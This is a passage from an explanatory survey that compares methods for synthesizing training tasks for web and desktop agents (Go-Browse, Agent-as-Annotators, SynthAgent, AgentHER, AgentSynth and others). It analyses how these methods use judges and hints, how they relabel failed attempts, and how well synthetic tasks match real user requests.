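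Tasks proposed after exploration may still be infeasible, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempts each one up to three times. If a GPT-4o judge accepts an attempt, Go-Browse keeps the task and that trajectory in the dataset. Otherwise, it discards the task. This filtering removed 403 tasks, which avoided about 3,200 further attempts and reduced the total number of steps by 13%.

The check can reject a feasible task that is difficult enough for Claude to fail three times. It can also accept an impossible task if the judge makes a mistake, and three tries give the judge three chances to make one. If the judge wrongly accepted 10% of failed attempts, independently each time, an impossible task would pass with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

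Two cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, then attempt the remaining tasks. Each makes two attempts from the page where the proposer wrote the task and two from the site's home page. Starting on the right page means the model doesn't have to find it, and this raised success rates, especially for Qwen and for pages deep within a site. The attempts from the home page are still necessary because an agent trained only on the others would get little practice at navigating.

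Gandhi and Neubig ran the system on 20 pages of each of the five WebArena sites. The judge accepted 9,504 trajectories and rejected 17,245. Collection cost about $976, or 10 cents per accepted trajectory, compared with 55 cents for AgentTrek. But the accepted trajectories average only 4.1 steps, about a third of AgentTrek's length, and roughly half of the proposed tasks only involve navigating to a page. The saving is therefore smaller per step, with each step costing about 2.5 cents compared with 4.5 cents for AgentTrek.

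### Is Go-Browse's data better than NNetNav's?

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the accepted trajectories raised its WebArena score from 8.3% to 21.7%. The same model trained with the same settings on NNetNav's WebArena data reached 18.8%. The 2.9-point difference is about 24 of the 812 tasks.

Gandhi and Neubig report a paired bootstrap test in an appendix, which repeatedly draws random sets of the benchmark's tasks and compares the two agents on each set. The Go-Browse agent won in 90.6% of 10,000 draws, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.094, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The test compares only one trained agent of each kind, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

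Go-Browse's advantage varied by site. It led by 11 points on the shop's administration pages and by 7 on the forum, but NNetNav led by 4.6 points on GitLab, which makes up a disproportionate share of NNetNav's data. On 300 tasks from other, live websites, the Go-Browse agent scored 5.33% and the NNetNav agent 4.00%, a difference of four tasks. NNetNav did better on the live websites least like WebArena's.

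Even a clear win for Go-Browse would not show that the forward order is better, because stronger models generated its data. Murty and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B for every role in their main dataset. Go-Browse used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to propose tasks, Claude to test them and GPT-4o to judge them. Claude completed 45.4% of WebArena tasks in Gandhi and Neubig's tests, while Llama-3.1-70B completed 17.1% in separate tests on part of the benchmark.

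The recorded actions differ less than these scores suggest. Claude produced 33.9% of the accepted trajectories, GPT-4o mini 36.6%, and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B 29.5%. But the two weaker models worked on tasks that Claude had apparently already completed, and GPT-4o selected their successes. Training only on the weaker models' trajectories would therefore not remove the advantage of stronger models.

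NNetNav's main dataset isn't purely reverse either. For each instruction the labeler wrote, Murty and colleagues had the agent make two new attempts, then kept whichever trajectory the judge scored highest, the original or one of the new ones. Some of the demonstrations are therefore forward attempts at goals that came from exploration. This makes the comparison with Go-Browse a poor test of forward versus reverse order, even apart from the difference in models.

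### Personas and hints in Agent-as-Annotators

Agent-as-Annotators, published in April 2026, copies how people divide the work of creating web tasks. One person designs the task, another carries it out and a third checks the result. Lù and Reddy give all three jobs to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with different information for each job.

1. The model writes 250 personas, each with a profession, skills and interests. One is a graphic designer who likes street art and analog photography.
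2. For each persona and each of six websites, an agent explores the site for 10 to 20 steps.
3. The model reads the exploration and writes two tasks. Each has an instruction and a hint about the expected outcome.
4. An agent attempts the task on a freshly reset site. It sees the instruction but not the persona, the exploration or the hint.
5. A judge sees the instruction, the hint and a record of the attempt, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

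One task for the graphic designer is to find a forum post about urban exploration and reply with a comment on the value of texture and grit. The hint defines success as the comment appearing on the post's page. It is important that the agent doesn't see the hint, because the trained agent won't have hints when it works for users.

The judge also checks whether the agent repeated actions without making progress, caused unintended effects or took an inefficient route. It judges success last, so that it looks for problems first. It accepted 2,322 of the 3,000 trajectories, with an average of 7.0 steps.

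Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on them raised its score from 31.0% to 41.5% on 381 WebArena tasks, the same score as the 27-billion-parameter version without fine-tuning. On basic tasks in ServiceNow, a business platform absent from the training data, its score rose from 33.3% to 51.5%. Exploring a few sites can therefore teach agents skills that also work elsewhere.

The score of 41.5% is nearly double Go-Browse's 21.7%, but the newer base model already scored 31.0% before training. The model that generated the data also had a large effect. In a separate test, Lù and Reddy trained an older Qwen model on data from three versions of Gemini. It scored 36.2% with data from Gemini 3 Pro, 27.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 24.9% with Gemini 3 Flash. The 11.3-point range is almost four times the gap between Go-Browse and NNetNav.

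### What the judge and the hints contributed

When Lù and Reddy removed the judge and trained on all 2,999 available trajectories, 677 more than before, the score fell by 4.5 points to 37.0%. But the agent still improved by 6 points without filtering, so most of the gain came from imitating Gemini's attempts, including the failed ones.

As a test of the hints, the judge assessed the same trajectories again without them. One agent was then trained on 600 trajectories accepted with hints, and another on 600 accepted without. They scored 37.8% and 35.4%, respectively. The 2.4-point difference is about nine tasks, and the two training sets were also different samples, so the benefit of the hints is uncertain.

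Removing the hints reversed 632 of the judge's 2,968 verdicts. In 144 of these cases, the judge had accepted the trajectory with the hint and rejected it without. Lù and Reddy call these false positives that the hints helped catch, but this seems backwards. The hints could only have helped catch false positives in the other 488 cases, where the judge rejected the trajectory with the hint and accepted it without.

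By these figures, the judge would have accepted about 2,670 trajectories, or nine in ten, if it had not been given hints. Around 18% of those would be trajectories that it rejected with hints, compared with 23% of the unfiltered data, so the judge did little filtering without hints.

The hints made the judge stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. Some of the 488 rejected attempts may have succeeded in a way the hint didn't describe. Lù and Reddy did not measure the judge's false positive rate against human labels, so the number of failures among the 2,322 accepted trajectories is unknown. The same model wrote the hints, attempted the tasks and judged the results, so it may have made the same mistake in all three roles.

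These tests also don't measure how much the exploration or the personas helped, because none removes either. Measuring the effect of the personas would have required regenerating all the tasks.

### Can only predefined tasks have hints?

Pipelines that label tasks after execution can also generate hints along with the instructions, so Lù and Reddy's argument that only pipelines that define tasks before execution can do this is wrong if taken literally. For example, a labeler that sees a teapot added to a basket can write the instruction "Put the cheapest teapot in the basket" and add the hint that the basket should contain the blue one for £12. The labeler has already seen this outcome, which a proposer would have to predict.

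The claim makes more sense when the judge checks the original trajectory. The labeler derived the hint from that trajectory, so the trajectory will nearly always satisfy the hint, even if the instruction is wrong. For example, if the labeler mistakes a delivery quote for a purchase, it may write "Buy the cheapest teapot" with the hint that the delivery charge should be visible. The judge would then have a reason to accept the false label. A proposer writes its hint before the attempt, so it can't fit the hint to the result.

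But a labeler's hint can help judge new attempts at the same instruction, because it records an outcome that the software can produce and that a new agent may or may not reach. Reverse synthesis could therefore supply hints for reinforcement learning, if someone first checks that the hint matches the instruction.

Hints written in advance can be wrong too. In one of Lù and Reddy's examples, the agent must add a laboratory notebook to the shopping cart and then go to the checkout. The hint first describes the right product but ends by requiring only that the cart contain "at least one item". A judge that relied on that sentence would accept any product.

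Other systems also write expected outcomes after exploring. In *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues, 2025), the proposer adds an answer to every task that asks for information, although the judge's prompt doesn't include the answer. In *OS-Helix* (2026), the proposer explores a desktop and then writes an instruction with observable success conditions, from which a separate step produces an executable check.

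### Separating order from information

The NNetNav and OS-Genesis comparisons varied both whether the goal was written before or after the actions and how much of the software the model had seen when it wrote the goal. Go-Browse and Agent-as-Annotators show that these can vary separately, because their proposers see many pages but still write each instruction before an agent attempts the task.

AutoPlay (Ramrakhya et al.) comes closest to testing the effect of information alone. An agent explores each Android app several times, using a summary of its earlier visits to look for something new. A proposer then generates tasks from these explorations and from guidelines for different kinds of task, such as using one feature or combining several. The paper compares this method with three alternatives. Each method generated 5,000 tasks for the same agent to attempt, and the resulting data was used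 to train the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model scored 19.5% on AndroidWorld before training.

| How the tasks were written | Tasks completed during collection | AndroidWorld after training |
|---|---|---|
| From a written description of the app, with guidelines | 21.3% | 28.8% |
| From exploration, without guidelines | 43.5% | 26.7% |
| From exploration, with guidelines | 46.0% | 38.2% |
| By summarizing a chain of short subtasks afterwards | 56.4% | 21.6% |

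Exploration improved the trained agent by 9.4 points. Both proposers wrote instructions first, so order can't explain the gain. The proposer without exploration had descriptions of every app, which the researchers wrote after exploring the apps by hand. But it didn't have the apps' current contents, so it often referred to events or files that didn't exist.

Part of the gain may come from having more data, because the comparison didn't control for the number of successful trajectories. The completion rates imply about 2,300 with exploration and 1,070 without. But exploration without guidelines also produced more data, about 2,180 successful trajectories, and the agent trained on them did slightly worse than the one trained without exploration. Exploration helped only when the task proposer also had good instructions on what to ask for.

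The last row is closer to reverse synthesis. A model proposes a short subtask, an agent attempts it, and this repeats three to eight times before a model writes one instruction for the whole session. This method had the highest completion rate, and the agent trained on its data performed worst. But its tasks were easier and less varied, and Ramrakhya and colleagues kept any session in which at least half of the subtasks succeeded. The result therefore reflects narrower exploration and a looser filter as well as writing the instruction after the session.

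Exploration can only reveal content that already exists, and a newly installed desktop program may have none. *OS-Helix* therefore adds suitable files before its proposer explores. *UltraCUA* (2025) also writes tasks after exploratory walks, but when a task needs particular content, the system then adds it to the environment so that the task is feasible. For example, it downloads photographs for an image-editing task.

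A clean experiment would start with one set of explorations and build four datasets from it:

1. **First page only:** a proposer sees the first page and writes tasks, which an agent then attempts.
2. **Exploration, then proposal:** the proposer reads the explorations before writing the tasks, and an agent attempts them.
3. **Labels with new attempts:** a labeler writes instructions for the explored trajectories, and an agent attempts those instructions from the start.
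4. **Labels with original trajectories:** the same instructions stay with the trajectories that the labeler saw.

Comparing the first two datasets would measure how much the information helps. Comparing the second and third would show whether labeling produces better goals than proposing when both start from the same explorations. The third and fourth have identical goals, so any difference between them would come from whether the agent acted before or after the instruction was written.

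Murty and colleagues built versions of the first, third and fourth datasets, but not the second, which is needed to separate the effect of better information from the effect of a better way of writing goals. AutoPlay provides the second dataset and a version of the first in which the proposer reads a description of the app.

All four datasets should use the same models for each role, and the attempting agent should know equally little about the explorations in each. The same judge should check every pair, including the final answers. The trained agents should start from the same base model, with several training runs for each dataset. The datasets should also have the same number of accepted trajectories and total steps. A second comparison could instead give each method the same budget, since a method that produces more usable data for the same money may be the better choice even if the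 agent learns less from each trajectory.

The test would also need about 3,600 tasks to reliably detect a gap of 2.9 points, judging by the bootstrap result for Go-Browse. WebArena has less than a quarter of that many.

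## Rewriting the goal to fit the attempt

In Go-Browse and Agent-as-Annotators, an instruction stays as the proposer wrote it, and a failed attempt is normally wasted. Several other systems change the instruction, either while the agent is working or after it has failed. If an agent in the teapot shop can't find the voucher it is supposed to apply, such a system drops the voucher from the task and keeps the attempt. This salvages training data, but some of the recorded actions may have served only the old goal, and the new goal is often easier.

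### A task that changes at every step in Explorer

*Explorer* starts in the forward order and ends in the reverse order, with GPT-4o in all four roles.

1. A proposer sees a site's home page, writes a rough task and takes the first action.
2. A refiner chooses each later action and updates the task to fit what the agent has done so far.
3. A summarizer reads all the actions and screenshots and writes the final instruction.
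4. A judge decides whether the trajectory fulfils it.

On Amazon, the rough task of finding today's deals became a request to check out with a particular Wi-Fi router at 36% off. The product and the discount were real, because the agent had seen both. The route through the deals is less convincing, since a customer who wanted that router would probably search for it.

The pipeline produced 175,000 trajectories, of which the judge rejected about 46%. The 94,000 it accepted cover 49,000 web addresses and average 7.7 steps. Each accepted trajectory cost $0.28, about half as much as AgentTrek's. Some rejected attempts had run into CAPTCHAs or unresponsive pages. In others the agent had shown no clear goal, for instance by looking at several products without appearing to try to buy one.

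In the paper, GPT-4o succeeded on 16% of 100 test tasks from the same pipeline when each task was fixed from the start. When it could adjust the task along the way, the judge accepted 54% of its attempts. The two setups may have differed in other respects, so this is a rough measure of how much a flexible goal helps. Still, the gap suggests that GPT-4o could not have produced many of these demonstrations if it had been given their final tasks at the start.

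Some of the accepted pairs are also false successes. The agent stops at any login or payment page, and the judge treats the task as complete if only those steps are missing. Stopping there is a sensible precaution on live websites, but one sample instruction is to purchase a particular sofa from IKEA, and an accurate label would have been "Take the sofa to the checkout."

The researchers fine-tuned two models on about 30,000 of the trajectories and tested them on the 83 tasks still accessible in Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark that uses live websites. Phi-3.5V's success rate rose from 2.4% to 18.1%, a gain of 13 tasks. Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 14.5% to 19.3%, a gain of only four tasks. Qwen2-VL-7B improved more on the simple MiniWoB++ pages, from 37.0% to 53.3%.

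### Revising only on conflict in SynthAgent

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) object in *SynthAgent* that constantly refining the task leaves the early actions mismatched with its final version. Supervised fine-tuning treats every recorded action as a step towards the final goal, including those the agent took before that goal existed.

Their system starts with a specific task, which GPT-4.1 derives from a single explored action as in OS-Genesis. The exploration is more systematic, though. It sorts the elements of each page into functional groups, about six per page, and tries up to two elements from each. During the attempt, GPT-4.1 revises the task only under one of three conditions:

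- the task assumes something that the site doesn't contain
- the task lacks a necessary detail, such as a username
- the agent is stuck, because three actions in a row had no effect or it has gone through the same loop twice

The revised task should stay close to the original, but the prompt allows GPT-4.1 to simplify it if the agent is blocked. After the attempt, GPT-4.1 reads the whole trajectory and can delete steps, swap two independent steps or discard the trajectory. It changed nothing in about 59% of its decisions and deleted steps in 39%. The average trajectory length fell from 8.8 to 7.5 steps.

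Wang and colleagues rebuilt three other methods with GPT-4.1 as well, so differences between teacher models don't distort this comparison. Each method supplied up to 500 pairs per *WebArena* site. The test used one task from each of the benchmark's templates, or about 226 tasks.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.80% | 8.85% |
| Explorer's method | 4.44% | 4.96% |
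| Forward, from a few example tasks | 11.50% | 13.33% |
| OS-Genesis's method | 13.27% | 14.60% |
| SynthAgent | 20.80% | 17.26% |

SynthAgent's lead over OS-Genesis was 17 tasks with the first model and six with the second.

The result for Explorer is probably unfair to the original system. The rebuilt version changed its goal 8.6 times per attempt and averaged 20.5 steps, compared with 7.7 steps for the original Explorer's accepted trajectories. It ran out of steps in 68.3% of its attempts. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to these unfinished attempts, which implies that they trained on them. The original Explorer's judge should have rejected most of them. Still, the data illustrates the problem of leftover actions. GPT-5.1 rated the tasks from the two methods about equally, at 73.1 out of 100 for Explorer and 72.6 for SynthAgent, but it gave Explorer's trajectories 36.4 and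 SynthAgent's 82.6.

The researchers also removed each kind of revision in turn and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B again.

| Revisions used | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Task and trajectory | 20.80% | 47 |
| Task only | 16.81% | 38 |
| Trajectory only | 15.93% | 36 |
| Neither | 15.93% | 36 |

Either revision alone made almost no difference, but with both, the agent completed 11 more tasks. This fits the explanation that revising the task makes it achievable but leaves stray steps, which the second revision removes. If each row comes from a single training run, these differences could still be partly due to chance. Even with neither revision, the agent completed six more tasks than with OS-Genesis's method, probably because the exploration was more systematic.

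GPT-4.1 judged 73.8% of the attempts complete without trajectory revision and 96.5% with it. This increase is hard to accept, because the agent took no further actions and deleting steps can't finish an unfinished task. Some agents may have reached the goal and then kept going, or the extra steps may have led the judge to mark finished attempts as incomplete. But GPT-4.1 both made the edits and judged the results, so it may have removed the evidence of failure.

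The edits can also make a trajectory inconsistent, because the recorded screenshots stay the same. If GPT-4.1 deletes the step that put a second teapot in the basket, the later screenshots still show two teapots.

### Editing the task and the trajectory together in SynWeaver

*SynWeaver* responds to another fault in SynthAgent. If a system can change only the task during the attempt, the task tends to drift towards describing what the agent has already done, and the instruction reads like a procedure instead of a request.

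In SynWeaver, Gemini 3 Flash attempts the task, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro intervenes under much the same conditions as in SynthAgent. It can revise just the task, but if the earlier steps are too messy, it also deletes or reorders them and rewrites the recorded reasoning. The agent then continues from the edited version. Afterwards, a program checks that the agent ended the attempt explicitly, stayed within the step limit and didn't repeat itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro tries to repair any pair that fails these checks, and the system discards the pairs it can't repair.

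The researchers compared joint editing with separate editing on the same tasks with the same models. Joint editing raised the share of successful attempts from 71.9% to 74.8% and the share of trajectories kept from 90.6% to 99.5%, and it lowered the cost per trajectory from $0.091 to $0.085. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 45 of 226 *WebArena* tasks after training on the jointly edited data and 34 after training on the separately edited data.

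This is better evidence for joint editing than the comparison with SynthAgent's published data, which came from the older GPT-4.1. In that comparison, SynWeaver led by seven tasks on *WebArena* and by 18 of 388 on *WebVoyager*.

Only about three quarters of the attempts succeeded, but the system kept nearly every trajectory, so about a quarter of the kept pairs were apparently failures that Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired by editing the record. A repair can add a final "done" action that the agent never took. The checking and repair stage still seems to help, because the trained agent's score fell from 19.91% to 14.60% without it.

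When SynWeaver revises only the task, the agent must be able to finish the new version in two or three more steps. This saves time, but an agent that gets stuck early in a long task will end up with a short one.

### Relabeling failures in AgentHER

AgentHER keeps a failed attempt unchanged and rewrites only its goal. One model lists what the agent achieved, and GPT-4o mini writes a request that those achievements would satisfy. The observations must support the new goal, and two different models must approve it. If no candidate passes both judges, though, the published algorithm can keep one that only GPT-4o mini has assessed, using 80% of the usual confidence threshold.

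Ding collected 3,000 failed attempts on *WebArena* and 5,000 on ToolBench, a benchmark in which agents call online services instead of operating a screen. AgentHER found acceptable new goals for 71.5% of the *WebArena* failures and 75.5% of the ToolBench failures. On ToolBench, human raters considered 96.0% of the accepted pairs in their sample valid, about the same share as on *WebArena*. Relabeling the 3,000 *WebArena* failures cost only $2.98 because the agent didn't have to repeat any attempts.

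Adding the relabeled failures to the training data also improved the agents. On 200 *WebArena* tasks held out of data collection, Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.8% when trained only on successful attempts and 26.5% when trained on both. Three other models gained 7.6 to 8.4 points.

Accurate goals can't explain all of this gain. When Ding assigned random goals to the failed attempts, the agent still reached 20.4%. Preference training, which teaches the model to prefer the new goal over the original one for the same trajectory, contributed another 2.5 points to the full system's score.

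Ding's own *WebArena* example shows how a relabeled pair can go wrong. The agent was originally asked to list which of the user's open issues in a GitLab project had not been updated in the last 30 days. It found 11 open issues, kept the eight with recent updates, and reported eight open issues, none of them stale. By these numbers, it should have listed the other three.

AgentHER replaced the request with one for all open issues, with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted the new request because the agent had seen all 11 issues. But the agent's mistake is still in the trajectory, which now counts as a successful demonstration of the new request even though it includes a pointless filter and ends with the wrong number of issues.

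AgentHER's first stage removes many poor trajectories but misses some. In 363 of the *WebArena* failures, the agent repeated one action at least three times. The system still accepted 21.5% of these, and training on them improved the agent by only 3.4 points, compared with 9.5 for the others.

### Keeping only the finished part in SE-GA

*SE-GA* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shortens the trajectory as well as rewriting the goal. If the first k steps of a failed attempt achieve a smaller goal g′, it keeps those steps with g′ as the instruction and discards the rest. This removes any failed actions at the end, which AgentHER would leave in place.

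In one example, an agent has to find out from BBC Sports when the next Major League Baseball game is and then create a reminder in Microsoft To Do. It fails, and the system replaces the task with finding the next game through the BBC Sports search bar. The new pair may be a good example of searching, but it leaves out the second app. The agent no longer has to remember the date and carry it between apps, which is a large part of what makes the original task difficult. The new wording also specifies which control to use.

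It is unclear how much this relabeling helps, because no experiment removes it alone. The complete system, which also includes a memory and reinforcement learning, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 25.5% to 39.0% on *AndroidWorld*. The relabeling's effect on task length is also uncertain, because Jin and colleagues report that 67% of their trajectories have one to seven steps and that the median is 12, and these figures can't both be true.

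### Trying the new goal in BREW

BREW gives an agent written advice instead of training it, and checks a relabeled goal by having the agent attempt it. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* that about half of the originally failed attempts became successes this way. BREW draws its advice from the new attempts so that it doesn't include leftover actions from the old ones. Relabeling raised the *OSWorld* score from 56.8% to 61.7% with OpenAI's o3 and from 65.8% to 68.3% with GPT-5.2.

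A model had written each goal in the other half to match what the agent did, yet the agent often failed when it had to achieve the goal on purpose. Either the description was wrong or the agent had succeeded partly by luck. Systems that keep the original trajectory don't test whether the agent can achieve the rewritten goal on purpose.

### More data, but easier goals

Suppose each customer of the teapot shop sets four conditions, for example that the teapot is blue, costs under £20, holds six cups and can be delivered tomorrow. If an agent satisfies each condition 70% of the time, independently of the others, it fulfils the whole request in 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of its attempts. Training on successes alone would discard the other 76%.

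If a labeler instead drops the conditions the agent missed from each request, over 99% of the attempts become usable. The dataset becomes four times as large, but the number of examples with all four conditions stays the same, so their share falls from 100% to 24%. The average request has 2.8 conditions.

The drift is worse in practice because some conditions are harder than others. If the agent usually gets the delivery date wrong, relabeling removes that condition more often than any other, so the added data has the fewest examples of setting the date correctly, which is what the agent most needs to learn.

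Relabeling can also remove examples that teach the agent to say when a request can't be met. In Ding's ToolBench example, the user wants a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that is open late on Sundays and has a vegan menu. No such restaurant exists, and the agent should tell the user that. The new goal omits the star and the late opening, so the agent's recommendation counts as a success.

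Easier goals are still useful for training, especially for weak agents. Training on the short tasks that Learn-by-interact extracted from longer attempts helped, and on ToolBench smaller models gained more from AgentHER than larger ones did. AgentHER also improved performance on held-out *WebArena* tasks, which shows that relabeled data can help an agent with requests that haven't been simplified. But later rounds helped less. The second and third added only 1.4 and 0.3 points, and the share of failures that AgentHER could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0% as the agent improved.

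A developer can keep both goals, returning the original to the reinforcement learning pool for another attempt if it is feasible and using the relabeled pair for supervised fine-tuning. The developer could also easily measure the drift by having one agent attempt both the original and the rewritten goals from the same starting states. If the agent succeeded much more often on the rewritten goals, the gap would show how much difficulty the rewriting had removed.

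## How closely synthetic goals match real requests

A goal can fit its trajectory perfectly and still be something no one would ask for. Realism is really four properties, and researchers can test each one separately. In the teapot shop they look like this:

1. The task can be done. "Change the delivery address on my last order" fails because the shop has no accounts.
2. A user might want it. An agent can open the help page and go back to the home page, but no customer needs that.
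3. It is about as common in the data as in real use. A customer may occasionally ask for the shop's company number, but far more of them are looking for a teapot.
4. A user would word it that way. A customer might type "cheapest blue teapot", while a model writes "Find the lowest-priced blue teapot, add one to the basket and stop before checkout."

Forward synthesis tends to produce tasks that someone might want done, because the proposer draws on general knowledge of how people use such software. Tutorials are an even better guide to what people want. However, tasks proposed this way often can't be completed. Reverse synthesis produces feasible tasks if the label accurately describes the recorded actions, but it can turn aimless clicks into tasks that nobody would request.

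Neither forward nor reverse synthesis measures how often users make each kind of request. Neither ensures natural wording, because a model writes the instructions in both. Many pipelines also prompt the model to write complete instructions, which are easier to judge but less vague than real requests.

Training results are a poor substitute for testing these properties. In the OS-Genesis experiment, agents trained on instructions that people had written for other devices performed worse than agents trained on synthetic goals. In PAE, screenshots from user demonstrations hardly affected the final score.

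### Filtering favors easy goals

Even if a proposer wrote a realistic mix of tasks, forward synthesis would distort it by keeping only the successes. Suppose it proposes 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, and the agent completes 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. A perfect judge then keeps 400 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, so 89% of the tasks in the dataset are easy.

In general, if a share qᵢ of the proposals is of kind i and the agent completes a share sᵢ of them, that kind's share of the filtered data is

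qᵢsᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼsⱼ.

A better judge can't correct this skew toward easy tasks, but more attempts can reduce it. If the agent made three independent attempts at each task and one demonstration were kept per completed task, it would complete 99% of the easy tasks and 27% of the hard ones, and the share of demonstrations that are easy would fall to 79%. In the original example, a developer could also give each hard demonstration eight times the weight of an easy one. That restores the proposer's mix, but it repeats the same 50 hard demonstrations.

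In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model write instructions for desktop tasks meant to take 5–10, 10–20 or 20–30 actions. An agent completed 64%, 33% and 11% of them, respectively. If the three lengths had started out equally common, keeping only the completed tasks would produce a set with 59% from the shortest group and 10% from the longest. The completed long tasks were probably among the easier ones, since a separate test agent completed 48% of them, not far below its 60% on the short tasks.

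Filtering can also remove particular skills from the training data. In AutoPlay, the agent that collected the data often failed at fine text editing, date pickers and moving between apps, and Ramrakhya and colleagues found that the agent trained on its successes was weak at the same things. Reinforcement learning could reintroduce those tasks, but to keep training stable, the team limited it to the roughly 8,000 of 20,000 phone tasks that the first agent had solved at least once.

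### Exploration limits what a labeler can ask for

Reverse synthesis doesn't need an agent to succeed at a chosen goal, but it can only produce goals from what the exploration reached. If each exploration has a 1% chance of reaching the teapot shop's returns form, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 explorations will all miss it. If the form requires the number of an existing order, an agent that starts without one will never complete a return, however often customers request one. Reweighting the examples can't fix this if none of them includes a return.

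In *GTA*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a site such datasets cover by crawling websites and counting the share of top-level pages, roughly one per function, that the tasks used. NNetNav's tasks covered 24.3% of these pages on Under Armour's site, and AgentTrek's covered 20.2% on ESPN's. Because these figures come from different sites, they don't show which method covers more. Low coverage may still be realistic, since most customers use only a few parts of a shop's site.

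More systematic exploration finds more functions but doesn't show how often people use them. The exploring agent in *MobileGUI-RL* (2025), for example, is more likely to choose parts of the screen it hasn't tried, so it explores an obscure setting about as much as the search box.

### Chaining solved subtasks in AgentSynth

AgentSynth avoids most of the bias towards short tasks by never asking its agent to solve a long one in a single attempt.

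1. GPT-4.1 sees a persona and a screenshot of an Ubuntu desktop, and proposes a task that takes at most five simple actions.
2. An agent attempts it in up to ten steps, and a judge checks the result. If the agent only partly succeeds, another model rewrites the subtask to describe what it did achieve.
3. A model proposes a follow-up that builds on the earlier subtasks. This repeats until there are six in total.
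4. A summarizer writes one instruction for the first n subtasks, where n sets the difficulty level from 1 to 6.

Each subtask starts in the forward order, but the model writes the long instruction afterwards, as in reverse synthesis. The pipeline produced usable trajectories 65% of the time at level 1, 57% at level 3 and 52% at level 6. Level 3 tasks average 23 steps, about as long as the one-shot tasks that succeeded only 11% of the time. The level 3 tasks were still hard for the test agent, which completed 20% of them when given only the final instruction.

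The chain of subtasks makes long tasks feasible, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone would want them done. In one example, a college student looks up the date of a graduation ceremony and opens a calendar. The next subtask is to scroll back month by month from March 2025 to June 2024, and the level 4 instruction includes this scrolling. By level 6, the task is to add the ceremony to the calendar with a reminder, which a student might well ask for. In another example, a teenager prepares to confront a parent about fossil fuel investments and ends up starting a pivot table from two numbers.

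Human raters judged 91% of a sample of 100 AgentSynth tasks to be feasible and realistic. They were asked, "Could a real human user plausibly complete this task using standard software tools?" Scrolling through a calendar passes that test, so a high rating is weak evidence that people would want the task done.

Even if raters were asked whether people would want each task done, their answers would not measure how often people request it, because the raters considered each task separately. If half of a dataset were sensible requests for pivot tables, raters could approve every one, even though few people spend half their time on pivot tables. To measure frequency, researchers would have to compare the whole dataset with a sample of real use.

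Many pipeline designers instead treat an even spread of tasks as a sign of quality. *ClawGym* (2026) reports that no category exceeds 12.5% of its tasks, and Lù and Reddy generated exactly 500 tasks for each of six sites. In SynthAgent, Wang and colleagues had a model score the diversity of each task set, giving a quarter of the points for having few near-duplicates. A log of real requests would probably score lower on near-duplicates, because people ask for the same things repeatedly.

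### What direct comparisons exist

No published study appears to have compared synthesized computer-use tasks with logs of real requests, or to have had people rate forward and reverse instructions side by side. Ramrakhya and colleagues say their tasks resemble a "natural task distribution", but they compared the tasks with the categories in *AndroidWorld* and *OSWorld*. Researchers chose those benchmark tasks partly because a program can check them, so the mix of tasks in the benchmarks may not match real use.

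Huang and colleagues ran the most relevant rater study. Three annotators with a computer science background scored 20 tasks from each of three datasets, AgentTrek, WebDS and GTA, on a scale of 1 to 3. AgentTrek's tasks come from tutorials, and WebDS is a curated benchmark of data questions. For GTA's own tasks, a model reads two related pages from a crawled site and writes a question that requires both.

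| Dataset | Complexity | Usefulness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek | 1.23 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| WebDS | 1.90 | 1.98 | 1.68 |
| GTA | 2.35 | 2.03 | 1.53 |

The tutorial tasks scored highest for realism and lowest for complexity. One GTA task is to find the combined price of two pairs of football cleats and which pair has the better rating. A shopper might want to know the rating, but probably wouldn't buy both pairs. The samples were small and agreement between raters was only fair, with a kappa of 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study also doesn't compare forward and reverse synthesis, because neither AgentTrek nor GTA writes its instructions from a completed interaction.

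Other papers have better methods for this comparison. In *WorkBorne* (2026), two experts rated matched tasks from three pipelines without knowing which pipeline produced each task. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), three outside phone users saw only the text of each task and judged whether a real user would phrase it that way. Under the rubric, "Top 3 expense categories this month" counts as natural, while requests in the language of developers or administrators count as contrived. "Delete every .apk file in Downloads" also counts as something a non-technical user would say, although many phone owners don't know what an .apk file is.

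Some collections of real requests also exist. *MyPCBench* (2026) has 184 tasks based on 2,749 use cases that people shared on the Discord server of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Of these tasks, 68% involve more than one application, so exploring a single app would not produce them. But the researchers removed near-duplicates, which removed most of the information about how common each request was. People who discuss an agent on Discord are also unlikely to be typical users.

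In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants chose their own tasks for a web agent. They used it to shop and find facts, and some also had it pass parts of the work to ChatGPT. A task proposer looking at a single shop or forum is unlikely to suggest handing work to ChatGPT.

Companies that run agents have much larger logs, but the published summaries are coarse. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites one finding that programming accounts for 58% of tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and another that people in knowledge-intensive occupations are the main users of Perplexity's Comet browser agent. Neither finding shows how common individual tasks are.

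### Real users in other settings

Two 2026 studies compare synthetic and real requests directly, although neither involves operating software through its interface.

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested questions for a university chatbot in Warsaw. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 that they had recently needed answered.

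| | Generated | From students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Share of the three most common topics | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Share of the three most-used sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions with no single source in the collection | 0% | 49% |

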